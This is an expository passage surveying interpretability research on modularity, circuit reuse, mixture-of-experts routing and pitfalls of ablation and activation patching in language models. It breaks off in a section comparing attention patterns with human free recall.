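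The network still got about 90% of both sums right when one pair's weights were removed from the hidden layers but not from the input and output layers. The hidden layers therefore seem to have contained several overlapping solutions rather than a single module per sum. A mask identifies weights that are sufficient for a function, but it doesn't rule out that other weights could also perform it.

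In another experiment, a network had to either add or multiply two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both. Removing the multiplication weights cut accuracy on addition to 20% in a feed-forward network and 1% in a recurrent one. Two different operations with the same inputs and outputs were thus harder to separate than two identical operations with separate ones. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where data enter and leave the network than on how similar the functions are.

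Networks also share fewer weights between tasks when they have spare capacity. In one experiment, a single network learned a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in a fixed scrambling of the pixels, so every layer after the first could have stayed the same. The tasks shared less than 20% of their weights until the network ran out of free ones. Initialising each new mask to favour weights already in use increased sharing considerably.

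None of these networks was a transformer, and Csordás and colleagues doubt that attention solves the problem. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so one multiplier could compute a × b and c × d in the same layer. But in a × b × c, the second multiplication depends on the result of the first, so it must happen in a later layer, which has different weights.

Csordás and colleagues also trained transformers on written mathematics problems and fitted masks using only the easy ones. The masked models did worse on hard problems of the same type, which they take as evidence that the models had not learned one general procedure. This evidence is weaker than in the addition task, because a harder problem may need new steps as well as repeated ones.

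### Heads shared between two language tasks

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found much more reuse among the attention heads of GPT-2 Medium. In one task, the model completes sentences such as "Matthew and Robert were at school. Robert gave a ring to", where the answer is "Matthew". In the other, it is given a list of objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to name the colour of the pencil.

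They traced each circuit with *path patching*, a form of interchange intervention that changes what one component sends to another while holding the other routes fixed. Both circuits begin with heads that detect a repeated word ("Robert" or "pencil") and finish with *mover heads* at the end of the prompt, which copy one of the candidate answers. In between, the name task uses *inhibition heads* to direct the mover heads away from the repeated name, while the colour task uses *content gatherer heads* to pass them information about which object the question is about.

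Of the 32 heads that were important in at least one of the tasks, 25 (78%) were important in both. Two random sets of the same size would share about two of the model's 384 heads. The overlap was much smaller with less similar tasks. A circuit for choosing a plausible end year for a war shared 3 of its 18 components with the name task and 4 with the colour task. A circuit for naming capitals shared 4 of its 16 components with both, all of them mover heads.

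To test whether heads do the same job in both tasks, Merullo and colleagues tried to repair the colour circuit. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three listed colours but picked the right one only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. The researchers forced four heads to attend to the two wrong colours: three inhibition heads and a *negative mover head*, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. This raised accuracy to 93.7%.

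The size of that improvement is weak evidence, because the intervention supplied information about which answers were wrong. Redirecting only the negative mover head, which can lower the wrong answers' scores without the rest of the circuit, raised accuracy to 78.1%. The effect on the mover heads is more informative, because they attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer after the researchers redirected the inhibition heads. The link between inhibition heads and mover heads therefore worked in the colour task as it does in the name task, although the model had not made good use of it before the intervention.

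Lan, Torr and Barez describe another case of reuse in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*. In both GPT-2 Small and Llama-2-7B, they identified a key sub-circuit for continuing sequences of numerals, number words and months. It detects the members of a sequence and predicts the next one.

Larger models may use different heads to perform the same type of operation in different tasks. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for the name and colour tasks in two larger versions of GPT-2. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although many of the listed heads in XL were still mover heads.

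### Why weights and heads give different answers

One head in GPT-2 Medium contains about 260,000 weights. Two tasks can depend on the same head but on different weights inside it, so measuring their overlap by heads will tend to give a higher figure than measuring it by weights.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each task, they selected a circuit made up of the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that were important in at least half of the examples. For most tasks, removing this circuit did more damage than removing a random set of components of the same size and type. However, removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. The difference was only 0.7 percentage points with one method of scoring components and 5.4 points with another.

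The result was the opposite for individual neurons. Removing the neurons important to a task harmed performance on that task far more than removing those important to another task, but which neurons were important varied greatly from one example to the next.

| Unit | Share of an example's important units that recur across the task | Specific to the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | 78% to 89% | Hardly |
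| Neurons | About 4% | Yes |

Feed-forward blocks account for much of the overlap between tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, they are about 4% of the components but make up as much as 41% of a circuit. A block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks that both need it may have little else in common. This objection is weaker against the 78% overlap that Merullo and colleagues found between the name and colour tasks, because they counted only attention heads, but it is still a reason to prefer their repair experiment as evidence of reuse.

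The design of the networks probably matters too. Unlike the networks with two adders, a language model receives every task through the same vocabulary and carries it in the same residual stream. Csordás and colleagues found that sharing follows common inputs and outputs, so one would expect more of it in a language model. They also found that networks share less when they have spare capacity, which would fit the falling overlap from GPT-2 Medium to XL. Training weight masks for Merullo's two tasks would show how much of the disagreement comes from the unit of measurement.

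### Training a network to be modular

Changing the training objective might favour modules even if ordinary training does not. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, researchers trained a feed-forward network with three hidden layers on five related rules, including a + b, ab and a(a + b), with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights. They silenced each weight in turn, measured the effect on each rule, and then kept only the weights most important for one rule.

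Without the penalty, these subnetworks were large and only partly preserved their rule. With a strong enough penalty, they were much smaller and performed nearly as well on their own rule as the full network, but worse on the others. Specialisation appeared mainly near the output. The last hidden block scored 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with it, on a measure that rises as each weight's influence concentrates on one rule. The first block stayed weakly specialised. A penalty on squared weights, which shrinks weights without removing them, had much less effect. Task-selective subnetworks also appeared in a very small transformer.

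The study scores each subnetwork relative to the full network it came from. This is a fair test of whether the subnetwork preserves a function, but it leaves out any accuracy the full network lost because of the penalty.

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* does measure that cost, in an image classifier without attention. The method divides a layer into several groups of neurons and keeps only the group that responds most strongly to each image. If q(x) is the distribution of response strength over the groups for image x, the training objective is

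$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\left(\overline{H(q(x))}-H(\bar q)\right)$$

Here H is entropy, which is low when one group dominates and high when all groups respond equally. The bars denote averages over a batch of images. The first entropy term favours the dominance of one group for each image. The second favours equal use of the groups over the whole batch, since otherwise one group could dominate for every image and leave the rest of the layer unused.

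On a set of 100 image classes, the routed network's accuracy was within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Classes of the same broad kind, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same group about three times as often as they would by chance, although the routing objective did not use the labels. An alternative method, which pushes the weights into clusters, reduced accuracy without giving the clusters meaningful roles.

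The groups could work alone only when training activated one group at a time. When all groups stayed active during training, they still became associated with particular classes but depended on one another. The method divided only one or two layers and left the earlier image-processing layers and the final classifier whole, so the small trade-off applies to a partly modular network.

### An attempt to separate recall from reasoning

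Some researchers have looked for much broader divisions in ordinary language models. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, compared the activity of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions. They then disabled the components that seemed to respond more to one type of question.

| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
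|---|---|---|
| Recall-preferring | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning-preferring | −3% | −14% |
| Random, same number | −2% | −2% |

At face value, this is a double dissociation. Each set of components acts as a control for the other, which provides a comparison that random controls cannot. But with 30 questions of each type, the larger effects amount to about five questions at most. The paper does not mention a separate set of questions for the ablation test, and its random controls match the selected components in number but not in layer or strength of activity.

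The choice of questions is a more serious problem. A typical recall question asks for the capital of France. Its reasoning counterpart states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. The reasoning prompt is much longer and, unlike the recall prompt, contains the answer. Components that differ between the two could handle long prompts or copy from the context, without being specific to reasoning. Other reasoning questions were translation puzzles in rare languages, which differ even more from the recall questions. A better control would ask for the same fact in the same words and vary only whether the prompt supplied it.

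The claim that early layers handle recall and later layers handle reasoning also conflicts with the paper's results. The layers it lists as consistently specialised for reasoning include 1, 2 and 18, while those it lists for recall range from 3 to 25. The abstract reports the pattern in three model families, but the paper describes experiments only on Qwen, and its conclusion leaves Llama and Mistral for future work. The results are therefore weak evidence for separate recall and reasoning modules.

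### How a mixture-of-experts router works

Designers can also build the division into the network. A *mixture of experts* replaces a layer's single feed-forward network with many, called experts, and a learned router sends each token to a few of them. The usual router multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix $W_r$ to give each expert a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$g(x)=\text{softmax}(W_rx),\qquad y=\sum_{i\in\mathcal T}g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

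Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert i, and $\mathcal T$ contains the k experts with the highest weights. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, their weights are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With k = 2, the layer runs only the first two experts, multiplies their outputs by 0.64 and 0.24, and adds the results. Some designs rescale the chosen weights to sum to one, which gives 0.73 and 0.27.

The formula resembles attention, but a router selects which weights process the vector at one position, whereas an attention head selects which positions to read from. The router brings in nothing from other tokens, so any information about who loves pie must reach the token through attention before it can affect the routing.

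An expert that receives more tokens early on also gets more training and may then attract still more tokens, so most designs penalise routers for using experts unevenly. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) tests whether the scoring rule or the rest of the training recipe matters more. It compares small models with 256 experts per layer, trained with either the usual linear router or one that scores each expert by the cosine similarity between the token's vector and a learned anchor.

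With the same recipe and three random seeds each, the linear and cosine routers reached nearly the same perplexity, 12.45 and 12.57 respectively (perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better). When training began with two experts per token instead of one, the cosine router had the slightly lower perplexity, 12.52 compared with 12.57 for the linear router. The experts were about equally coherent with either router.

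Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that specialisation is driven by the recipe, which includes a schedule for the number of experts per token at each stage and a penalty that keeps each expert's use within a set range. Their matched comparison directly supports only the narrower claim that the type of router made little difference. The evidence for the recipe's role comes from their other comparisons, in which changing the schedule slightly altered the coherence scores and adjusting the penalty cut the share of unused experts from about 30% to between 0 and 6%. Between 44% and 54% of the specialisation was syntactic, so many experts responded to types of word rather than subjects.

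### What a large expert responds to

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested whether each expert handles a subject such as medicine or mathematics, or instead handles several unrelated functions. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Many of the features correspond to a recognisable topic or construction. They predicted the routing in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, from these features with an F1 score of 0.73.

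For each expert, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and generated a short description of each. They then grouped the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with a single subject should have all 20 features in one cluster, whereas 20 features assigned at random would fall into about 16.6 clusters. The experts' features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B. Experts are therefore more coherent than random sets of features, but each typically covers many subjects.

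The prediction of one cluster is a strict version of the single-subject idea, because with 50 clusters, diseases, anatomy and surgery might count as three meanings, although a reader would call all three medicine. The method also assigns each feature to at most one expert, which helps distinguish the experts but hides any features they share. Even so, descriptions that combined several features predicted an expert's activity better than descriptions based on the tokens it received, scoring 0.49 compared with 0.30.

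Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations for the mixture. Unrelated functions rarely occur together, so one expert can hold several of them with little interference. The penalty on uneven use may also prevent experts from specialising in a subject, because if a training batch covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each one over many experts. This second effect may be weak in OLMoE, whose batches contain about four million tokens and probably cover many subjects.

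### Steering through very small experts

If an expert is small enough, it might have room for only one function. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, built models of 76 to 84 million parameters with 8,192 experts, each of which reads along one direction of the token's vector and writes along another. To see what an expert writes, they listed the words whose scores its output raises most. One expert raised the scores of "before", "after" and "prior", and another raised those of the names of European capitals.

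They call such experts "monosemantic by construction", meaning that the design limits each one to a single meaning, but their own inspection does not support this for most experts. About 15% were clear specialists, and 65% mixed several meanings to a moderate degree. Most of the others collected very common tokens and formatting marks or turned one type of word into another. An expert that writes in one direction can still raise the scores of unrelated words that lie along that direction.

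The clear specialists affect the output. In one test, Ternovtsii and Bilak shifted the router's input towards the anchor of an expert that specialises in words about time. The total probability of those words rose from 0.17 to 0.49 on prompts suited to them, and it rose in 98% of cases on a more varied set of 44 prompts. But the shift changes the router's scores for every expert in the layer, so the result shows control through a region of the routing space more than through one expert.

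Blocking a single expert is a more specific test. It reduced the probability of time words by 33.7% and of place names by 23.2%, but blocking the experts chosen for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" changed almost nothing. Ternovtsii and Bilak explain that the router rarely selected those two experts on the test prompts. As a control, they blocked random experts, which had no effect. But the router selects only about a dozen of the 1,024 experts in a layer, so a random one would usually have been inactive anyway. Blocking a different expert that was active on the same prompt would be a fairer comparison.

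The best evidence comes from replacing an expert's output direction. Doing this to the place-name expert cut the probability of place names by 45.8% on relevant prompts and had no effect on control prompts. Steering also worked in models with linear routers, so these effects do not depend on the cosine design, which mainly makes it easier to tell what an expert does.

These results are compatible with those of Lasy and colleagues. The experts in gpt-oss-20b are full feed-forward networks with room for many functions. The two studies also measured different things, since Lasy and colleagues described the inputs routed to an expert and Ternovtsii and Bilak described the words that an expert's output makes more likely. An expert that always promotes place names could still receive many unrelated contexts.

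A router of this kind performs structured retrieval from the model's weights in a limited sense, because the address and the stored item can be changed independently. Shifting the router's input changes the address without altering the experts, and an expert can be rewritten without affecting the address. But these experts return a tendency to use certain words, which is close to what surface completion relies on. An expert that raises the probability of "Paris" and "Berlin" cannot by itself determine which city the passage says Christopher lives in.

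## What interpretability experiments can and cannot distinguish

An attention head that attends to the right word, a probe that recovers the word and an intervention that changes the answer provide different kinds of evidence. For each of seven common tests, the table gives the result to expect if a model answers "Who loves pie?" by retrieval, the result to expect if it answers by surface completion, and a common way for the test to mislead.

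| Test | Retrieval by address | Surface completion | Usual false result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map | Attention follows the binding when two names trade places | Attention stays on the last or commonest name | A head attends strongly but carries nothing that the output uses |
| Probe | A classifier can read the address separately from the item | It can read words and their order, but no binding | The network contains the information without using it |
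| Ablation | Removing the lookup harms answers that only the text supplies | Removing it harms common continuations just as much | Other parts compensate, so an important part looks unnecessary |
| Patching | Moving the address changes the answer | Moving a word's identity changes the answer | The moved vector already contained the answer |
| Interchange with separated predictions | The model gives the item at the new address, which is the answer to neither prompt | It gives one of the two original answers or a common word | Two cues lead to the same item, and one gets credit for both |
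| New or rare tokens | Accuracy stays the same if the arrangement does | Common words replace the right ones | Poorly learned vectors weaken a real lookup |
| Transfer across conditions | A circuit found on some prompts works on others | It fails where the familiar word patterns are missing | Loose scoring lets an incomplete circuit pass |

Attention maps and probes are mainly useful for finding candidate mechanisms. The most informative experiments are interchanges in which each explanation predicts a different word, as in the lists that Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed to separate three binding mechanisms. Transfer is weaker evidence than it looks, because a shortcut also transfers if it works in both conditions. For example, He and colleagues found a model using a distance rule instead of a reachability search, and the rule worked on graphs far larger than those in training.

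### Different circuits for the same copying task

Researchers often treat a difference between two circuits as evidence of two mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this inference on a task that always follows the same rule. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model must then produce the target word. Niu and colleagues had already found that models copy rare tokens less accurately, so a separate circuit for rare words seemed possible.

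Bayat Makou and colleagues prepared four sets of 703 words, matched for word length, with each set drawn from a different frequency band in the training text of five Pythia models. A fifth condition drew words from all four sets in proportion to their frequency. They searched for circuits with ACDC, a method that starts with every connection between attention heads and feed-forward blocks. It replaces what one connection carries with the value from a corrupted prompt and discards the connection if the output hardly changes. They ran the search three times for each condition in each model, which produced 75 circuits.

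The circuits looked specialised. In four of the five models, circuits for rarer words were larger. In all five, circuits from the same band shared slightly more connections than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable. The table gives this overlap as Jaccard similarity, and each circuit's accuracy on its own condition and on the others.

| Model size (parameters) | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on others |
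|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Most of the variation came from the search. In the largest model, two circuits for the same band had a similarity of only 0.385, yet circuits worked almost as well on other conditions as on their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues use the term *phantom specialisation* for differences in circuit structure without corresponding differences in what the circuits compute. They suggest the model has several interchangeable routes, and small differences in the input determine which ones the search keeps.

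In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more frequent words, while circuits from the two more frequent bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer words, a difference the averages don't show. Circuit size may explain this asymmetry, because the larger circuits contain most of the connections in the smaller ones. In a second task, which required verbs to agree with their subjects, circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

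### What the circuits share

Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Those that appeared in all five recovered only 71.4% in the smallest model and 13.7% in the largest. The shared core therefore consists of overlapping routes that recur in most conditions, and no single fixed set of connections accounts for the behaviour.

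Bayat Makou and colleagues also started from the strict core, the connections found in all five conditions, and added each condition's "band-specific" connections. The additions improved accuracy on other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on the condition they came from. On that condition, the improvement equals the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit, yet the paper reports elsewhere that connections unique to one condition add almost nothing. The added sets therefore probably included connections that several conditions share, which one would expect to transfer.

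Their interchange test is also weaker evidence than the direct transfer of whole circuits. They moved the residual vector at the last position between prompts from different bands, and in the four larger models the output followed the moved vector at least 94% of the time. This worked best in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24 in the largest model, where the vector may already have contained the answer. If so, the result would show that rare and common answers share a format, but it would reveal little about how the model found them.

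Predictions for rare words reached their final form later, at 78% to 90% of the model's depth, compared with 61% to 72% for frequent words. The cause of this delay, which was largest in the biggest model, is unknown.

The scoring method can hide how incomplete a circuit is. Strict scoring keeps only the connections that the search selected. Loose scoring keeps every outgoing connection from any component with at least one selected connection, so a head with 50 outgoing connections would keep all 50 even if the search selected only one. On the strict core, accuracy was 0.51 to 0.99 with loose scoring and 0.12 to 0.62 with strict scoring. Loose scoring inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Merullo and colleagues measured the 78% overlap between two tasks in heads, so it does not establish that the tasks use the same connections between those heads.

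### A control with two known mechanisms

To check that their methods could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers to switch between two rules according to a cue at the start of the prompt. Under one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the context and answer from a table of token pairs it had memorised in training.

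In six of the seven models that learned both rules, disabling the attention heads in the last three of four layers impaired copying and spared the memorised answers. Disabling the feed-forward blocks in those layers had the opposite effect. The researchers established this before searching for circuits, so they already knew that the two rules used different parts of the network.

The search then found the difference in all six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for different rules. In a choice between two answers, a circuit for one rule scored only 0.58 on the other rule. The components specific to one rule did not help on the other.

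This control is relevant to the distinction between retrieval and memory, because one rule requires looking up an item in the text and the other requires recalling it from the weights. But it is an easy case, since the division between attention and feed-forward blocks is unusually clean, so success does not show that the method would detect two mechanisms that share most of their components in a pretrained model.

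The main experiment also had limited statistical power. For it to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage on a circuit's own condition, the advantage had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers found a significant advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models, but they attribute it to the ablation method because it disappeared when they replaced activations with zeros.

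That explanation is uncertain. Replacing activations with zeros reduced the three largest models' performance almost to chance, which left little to measure. With average activations instead, the advantage in those models was about 5 to 7 points, larger than before but not statistically significant. The results are good evidence against separate mechanisms like those in the control, but slight specialisation remains possible.

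The study did not test for specialisation by token position or among features inside a component. ACDC keeps or removes a connection at all positions at once, so it would not reveal a connection that serves rare words at one position and common words at another. A head could also use different internal directions for rare and common words. This possibility matters because Li and Subramani found that neurons were specific to a task even when the blocks containing them were not.

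The verb-agreement task produced another 75 circuits that also transferred broadly. The advantage on a circuit's own band was significant only in the 410-million-parameter model, where it was 1.9 points. The researchers did not repeat the interchange test on this task.

### Compensation after ablation

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant, because later parts of the network may compensate for its removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter language model and 1,209 prompts that ask for facts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. At middle layers, changes later in the network restored about 70% of the score that the answer had lost, so ablating a layer that normally added 1.0 to the score would lower the final score by only about 0.3.

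Two changes compensated for the ablated attention layer. A later attention layer sometimes contributed more than usual, as a backup would. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the model's preferred answer, also lowered it less. When the researchers ablated attention layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation came from feed-forward layers. Much of the apparent repair may therefore be weaker suppression rather than a second lookup.

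Earlier researchers had suggested that dropout might cause backup behaviour, because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training. McGrath and colleagues observed backup behaviour in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not required.

Comparing two measurements can help detect whether later layers compensate for an ablated component. The *direct effect* is what the component contributes to the output when everything else stays fixed. The *total effect* is the change in the output after all later layers have responded to the ablation. A large direct effect with a small total effect is a sign of compensation. Compensation was usually incomplete, so ablation still provided some information.

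This comparison works best for components that write the answer. A head that finds the address for another head may have almost no direct effect even if the lookup depends on it. To test such a head, an experimenter could prevent the suspected backups from changing, or remove them along with the head. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers during factual recall, so the 70% figure may not apply to individual heads that retrieve from a text.

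### A direction that changes the answer for the wrong reason

Replacing a whole activation with one from another prompt transfers all the information it contains. To be more selective, researchers often patch along one direction, replacing only the activation's component in that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can produce the expected answer through a pathway the network does not normally use.

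Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output y through three hidden units:

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3$$

The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output, but its value is always 0. The third varies with the input and affects the output.

Suppose the network receives 1 and the experimenter patches in activity from a run on 5. Replacing the third unit changes the output to 5, as expected. Patching along a direction that combines the first two units equally also gives 5, because it changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first unit is disconnected from the output but differs between the two runs, and the patch transfers part of that difference to the dormant second unit.

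Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using the same kind of name task as Merullo and colleagues. A prompt mentions Mary and John, then breaks off as John gives someone a bottle of milk, and the model has to continue with "Mary". They found a direction using *distributed alignment search*, which trains a direction so that patching along it has a chosen effect. Here, the chosen effect was to make the model act as if the two names had traded places. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

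| What they patched | Feed-forward layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The direction in the feed-forward layer lost most of its effect without the disconnected part, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect and closely matched the direction to which the name-copying heads were most sensitive. Patching a direction can therefore locate information that a network uses, if the experimenter runs further checks.

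Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They argue that activations normally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a useful direction may well have a disconnected part. They apply the removal test to the third unit in the small network, which everyone agrees carries the input to the output. Removing its disconnected part lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8, so the test seems to reject a correct explanation.

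The calculation depends on the length of the remaining vector, and patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the loss larger, but rescaling changes the hidden values to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and returns the output to 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because only one direction can affect a single output number. The removal test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, so the comparison in GPT-2 is more useful.

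Wu and colleagues also point out that the feed-forward patch made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that several components often share a signal, so a component can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer. They also report a stronger version of the effect in factual recall, where patches changed the model's answers but stopped doing so once the disconnected part was removed. The low success rate in the name task cannot explain that result.

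Patching the residual stream is safer because every update at a position passes through it. Variengien and Winsor exchanged whole residual vectors, as did Gur-Arieh and colleagues, so misleading directions do not affect their main results.

### Several valid explanations for one network

Even with reliable interventions, more than one explanation may fit all the results. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe work by Méloux and colleagues, who examined feed-forward networks trained on Boolean functions, which combine true and false inputs. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of each circuit and several algorithms that matched the same network under intervention. The number of valid explanations grew quickly with network size.

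Two algorithms can compute the same function through different intermediate steps. For example, a network can compute "exactly one of A and B is true" as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both give the same answer for all four possible inputs, so a behavioural test cannot distinguish them. An intervention can do so only if the network represents one set of steps and not the other.

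Having several explanations that fit the same evidence is a serious problem for a claim to have found the only circuit for a behaviour, but less serious for a claim about a property that all the explanations share. Suppose three circuits could explain how a model answers "Ann", and in each one an experimenter can change the address without changing the names. The evidence would then support structured retrieval even though the circuit remained unknown. It would be harder to settle whether the model has a retrieval module, because the three circuits might divide the work among different parts.

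### Flexible alignment maps

*Causal abstraction* explains a network by matching its activations to the variables of a simpler algorithm. An *alignment map* is the function that translates between the two. In distributed alignment search, as *MIB* (2025) describes it, the map is a rotation of the activation h by a learned matrix Q:

$$\mathcal F(h)=Q^{\top}h$$

After the rotation, the first k coordinates stand for the algorithm's variable. According to *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), training chooses the rotation that maximises interchange accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. Researchers later use this same score as evidence.

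A rotation can do little computation, but a more flexible map could perform the whole lookup itself. Suppose a researcher claims that a layer stores "which clause" as an address, and allows the map to be any reversible function. The map could identify each prompt from its activation and, for every combination of clause and text, select an activation that makes the later layers produce the required name. If the network answers ordinary prompts correctly and its later layers can produce every name, interchange accuracy on those prompts could reach 100% even if the network uses a shortcut.

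One remedy is to restrict the map to a rotation and a few coordinates, then test it on names and sentence forms that were not in its training data. Makelov and colleagues tested their directions this way and found that overfitting was a concern when the training prompts contained few names. However, a linear map may miss information that the network stores non-linearly.

Linearity is not a sufficient safeguard either. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the feed-forward layer's weights with random matrices, they still found a direction in it that changed GPT-2's answers, with an even stronger effect. Any search for an alignment should therefore also be run on a version of the network in which the proposed mechanism cannot exist. If the search succeeds there too, its success in the trained network is weak evidence for the mechanism.

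### A neuron that indicates a route

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) describes a signal that is easy to interpret but seems to control almost nothing. Neuron 2123, one of 3,072 in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, is strongly active on 11.3% of tokens, often fragments of words. A group of 19 other neurons tends to be active on the same tokens. Some of them push the output towards common words such as "the" and "in", and others suppress unsuitable candidates. Balogh calls this group an exception handler and treats neuron 2123 as an indicator that the group is active.

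A probe could use this neuron to predict well which group was active, but that would not show that the neuron switches the group on. Setting the neuron to zero changes the model's perplexity by less than 0.1%, a result Balogh cites from his own earlier work. He compares the neuron to a vote counter, whose removal does not change the election.

Four other neurons are active on almost exactly the same tokens, so they might have acted as backups and hidden this neuron's importance. But disabling all five raised perplexity by only 0.2%, and disabling all 20 neurons in the group raised it by 2.1%.

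The network's structure gives a stronger reason to reject the idea that neuron 2123 controls its neighbours. Neurons in one feed-forward layer all compute their activity from the same input, and none receives another's output, so neuron 2123 cannot switch on the others at the same token. Whatever they have in common must come from earlier layers. A mixture-of-experts router differs because its scores determine which experts run.

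The term "route" also overstates the separation, because every token passes through the whole layer. The experiment shows that a neuron can accurately indicate a pattern of activity without causing it. Similarly, a head whose attention shifts whenever a model retrieves a name could indicate the retrieval without causing it.

### Tests that would justify a claim of modular retrieval

The following tests would together make a strong case that a model retrieves items by address and does so with a separable, reusable part:

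1. **Rule out shortcuts in behaviour.** Vary the pairing of names and foods, their order and their frequency independently. Include new names and new sentence forms. The model should answer correctly where rules based on recency, frequency and neighbouring words all fail.
2. **Find candidate parts.** Use attention maps and probes, and repeat the probes on an untrained network. Darade and Thorat could read some intermediate results before training had begun.
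3. **Change the address and the item separately.** Choose prompts in which the new address leads to a word that is the answer to neither prompt, and state in advance what each rival explanation predicts. If the swap uses a learned direction, remove the disconnected part, patch the whole activation and repeat the search with random weights.
4. **Remove the candidate part.** State the positions at which it is disabled, and compare the damage with that from an equally active part of the same layer. Measure direct and total effects, then remove any backups as well.
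5. **Repeat the search for the circuit.** Extract it several times in each condition, keep the connections that recur and score only those. Test every circuit on every condition, and include a control with two mechanisms known to differ.
6. **Test separability in both directions.** Disabling retrieval from the text should leave another ability intact, such as recalling facts from the weights. Disabling that ability should leave retrieval intact.
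7. **Test reuse.** Move an address from a question about foods into a question about cities, and check that the same part fetches the corresponding city. Disabling that part should harm both tasks.

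## Attention patterns compared with human free recall

Some evidence about retrieval in language models comes from its resemblance to human recall. When a word recurs in a text, certain attention heads attend most to words near its first occurrence. Similarly, people recalling a list tend to follow one word with another that was near it in the list. Models and people may search memory by a similar method, or different methods may produce similar patterns.

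### Free recall and its measures

In a free-recall experiment, people study a list of words one at a time and then recall as many as they can in any order. Psychologists use three main measures:

- The *serial position curve* gives the probability of recalling the word at each position in the list.
- The *probability of first recall* shows where in the list people start.
- The *lag-based recall probability* describes the steps between successive words. A step from the third word to the fourth has a lag of +1, and a step from the third to the first has a lag of −2.

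For each lag, the last measure divides the number of steps people took by the number they could have taken:

$$\text{CRP}(\text{lag})=\frac{\text{steps taken with that lag}}{\text{steps possible with that lag}}$$

Suppose the list is "lamp, river, coin, bread, glove" and someone recalls "coin, bread, lamp, river". The steps have lags of +1, −3 and +1. A step counts as possible only if it leads to a word the person has not yet recalled.

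| Lag | Possible | Taken | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |
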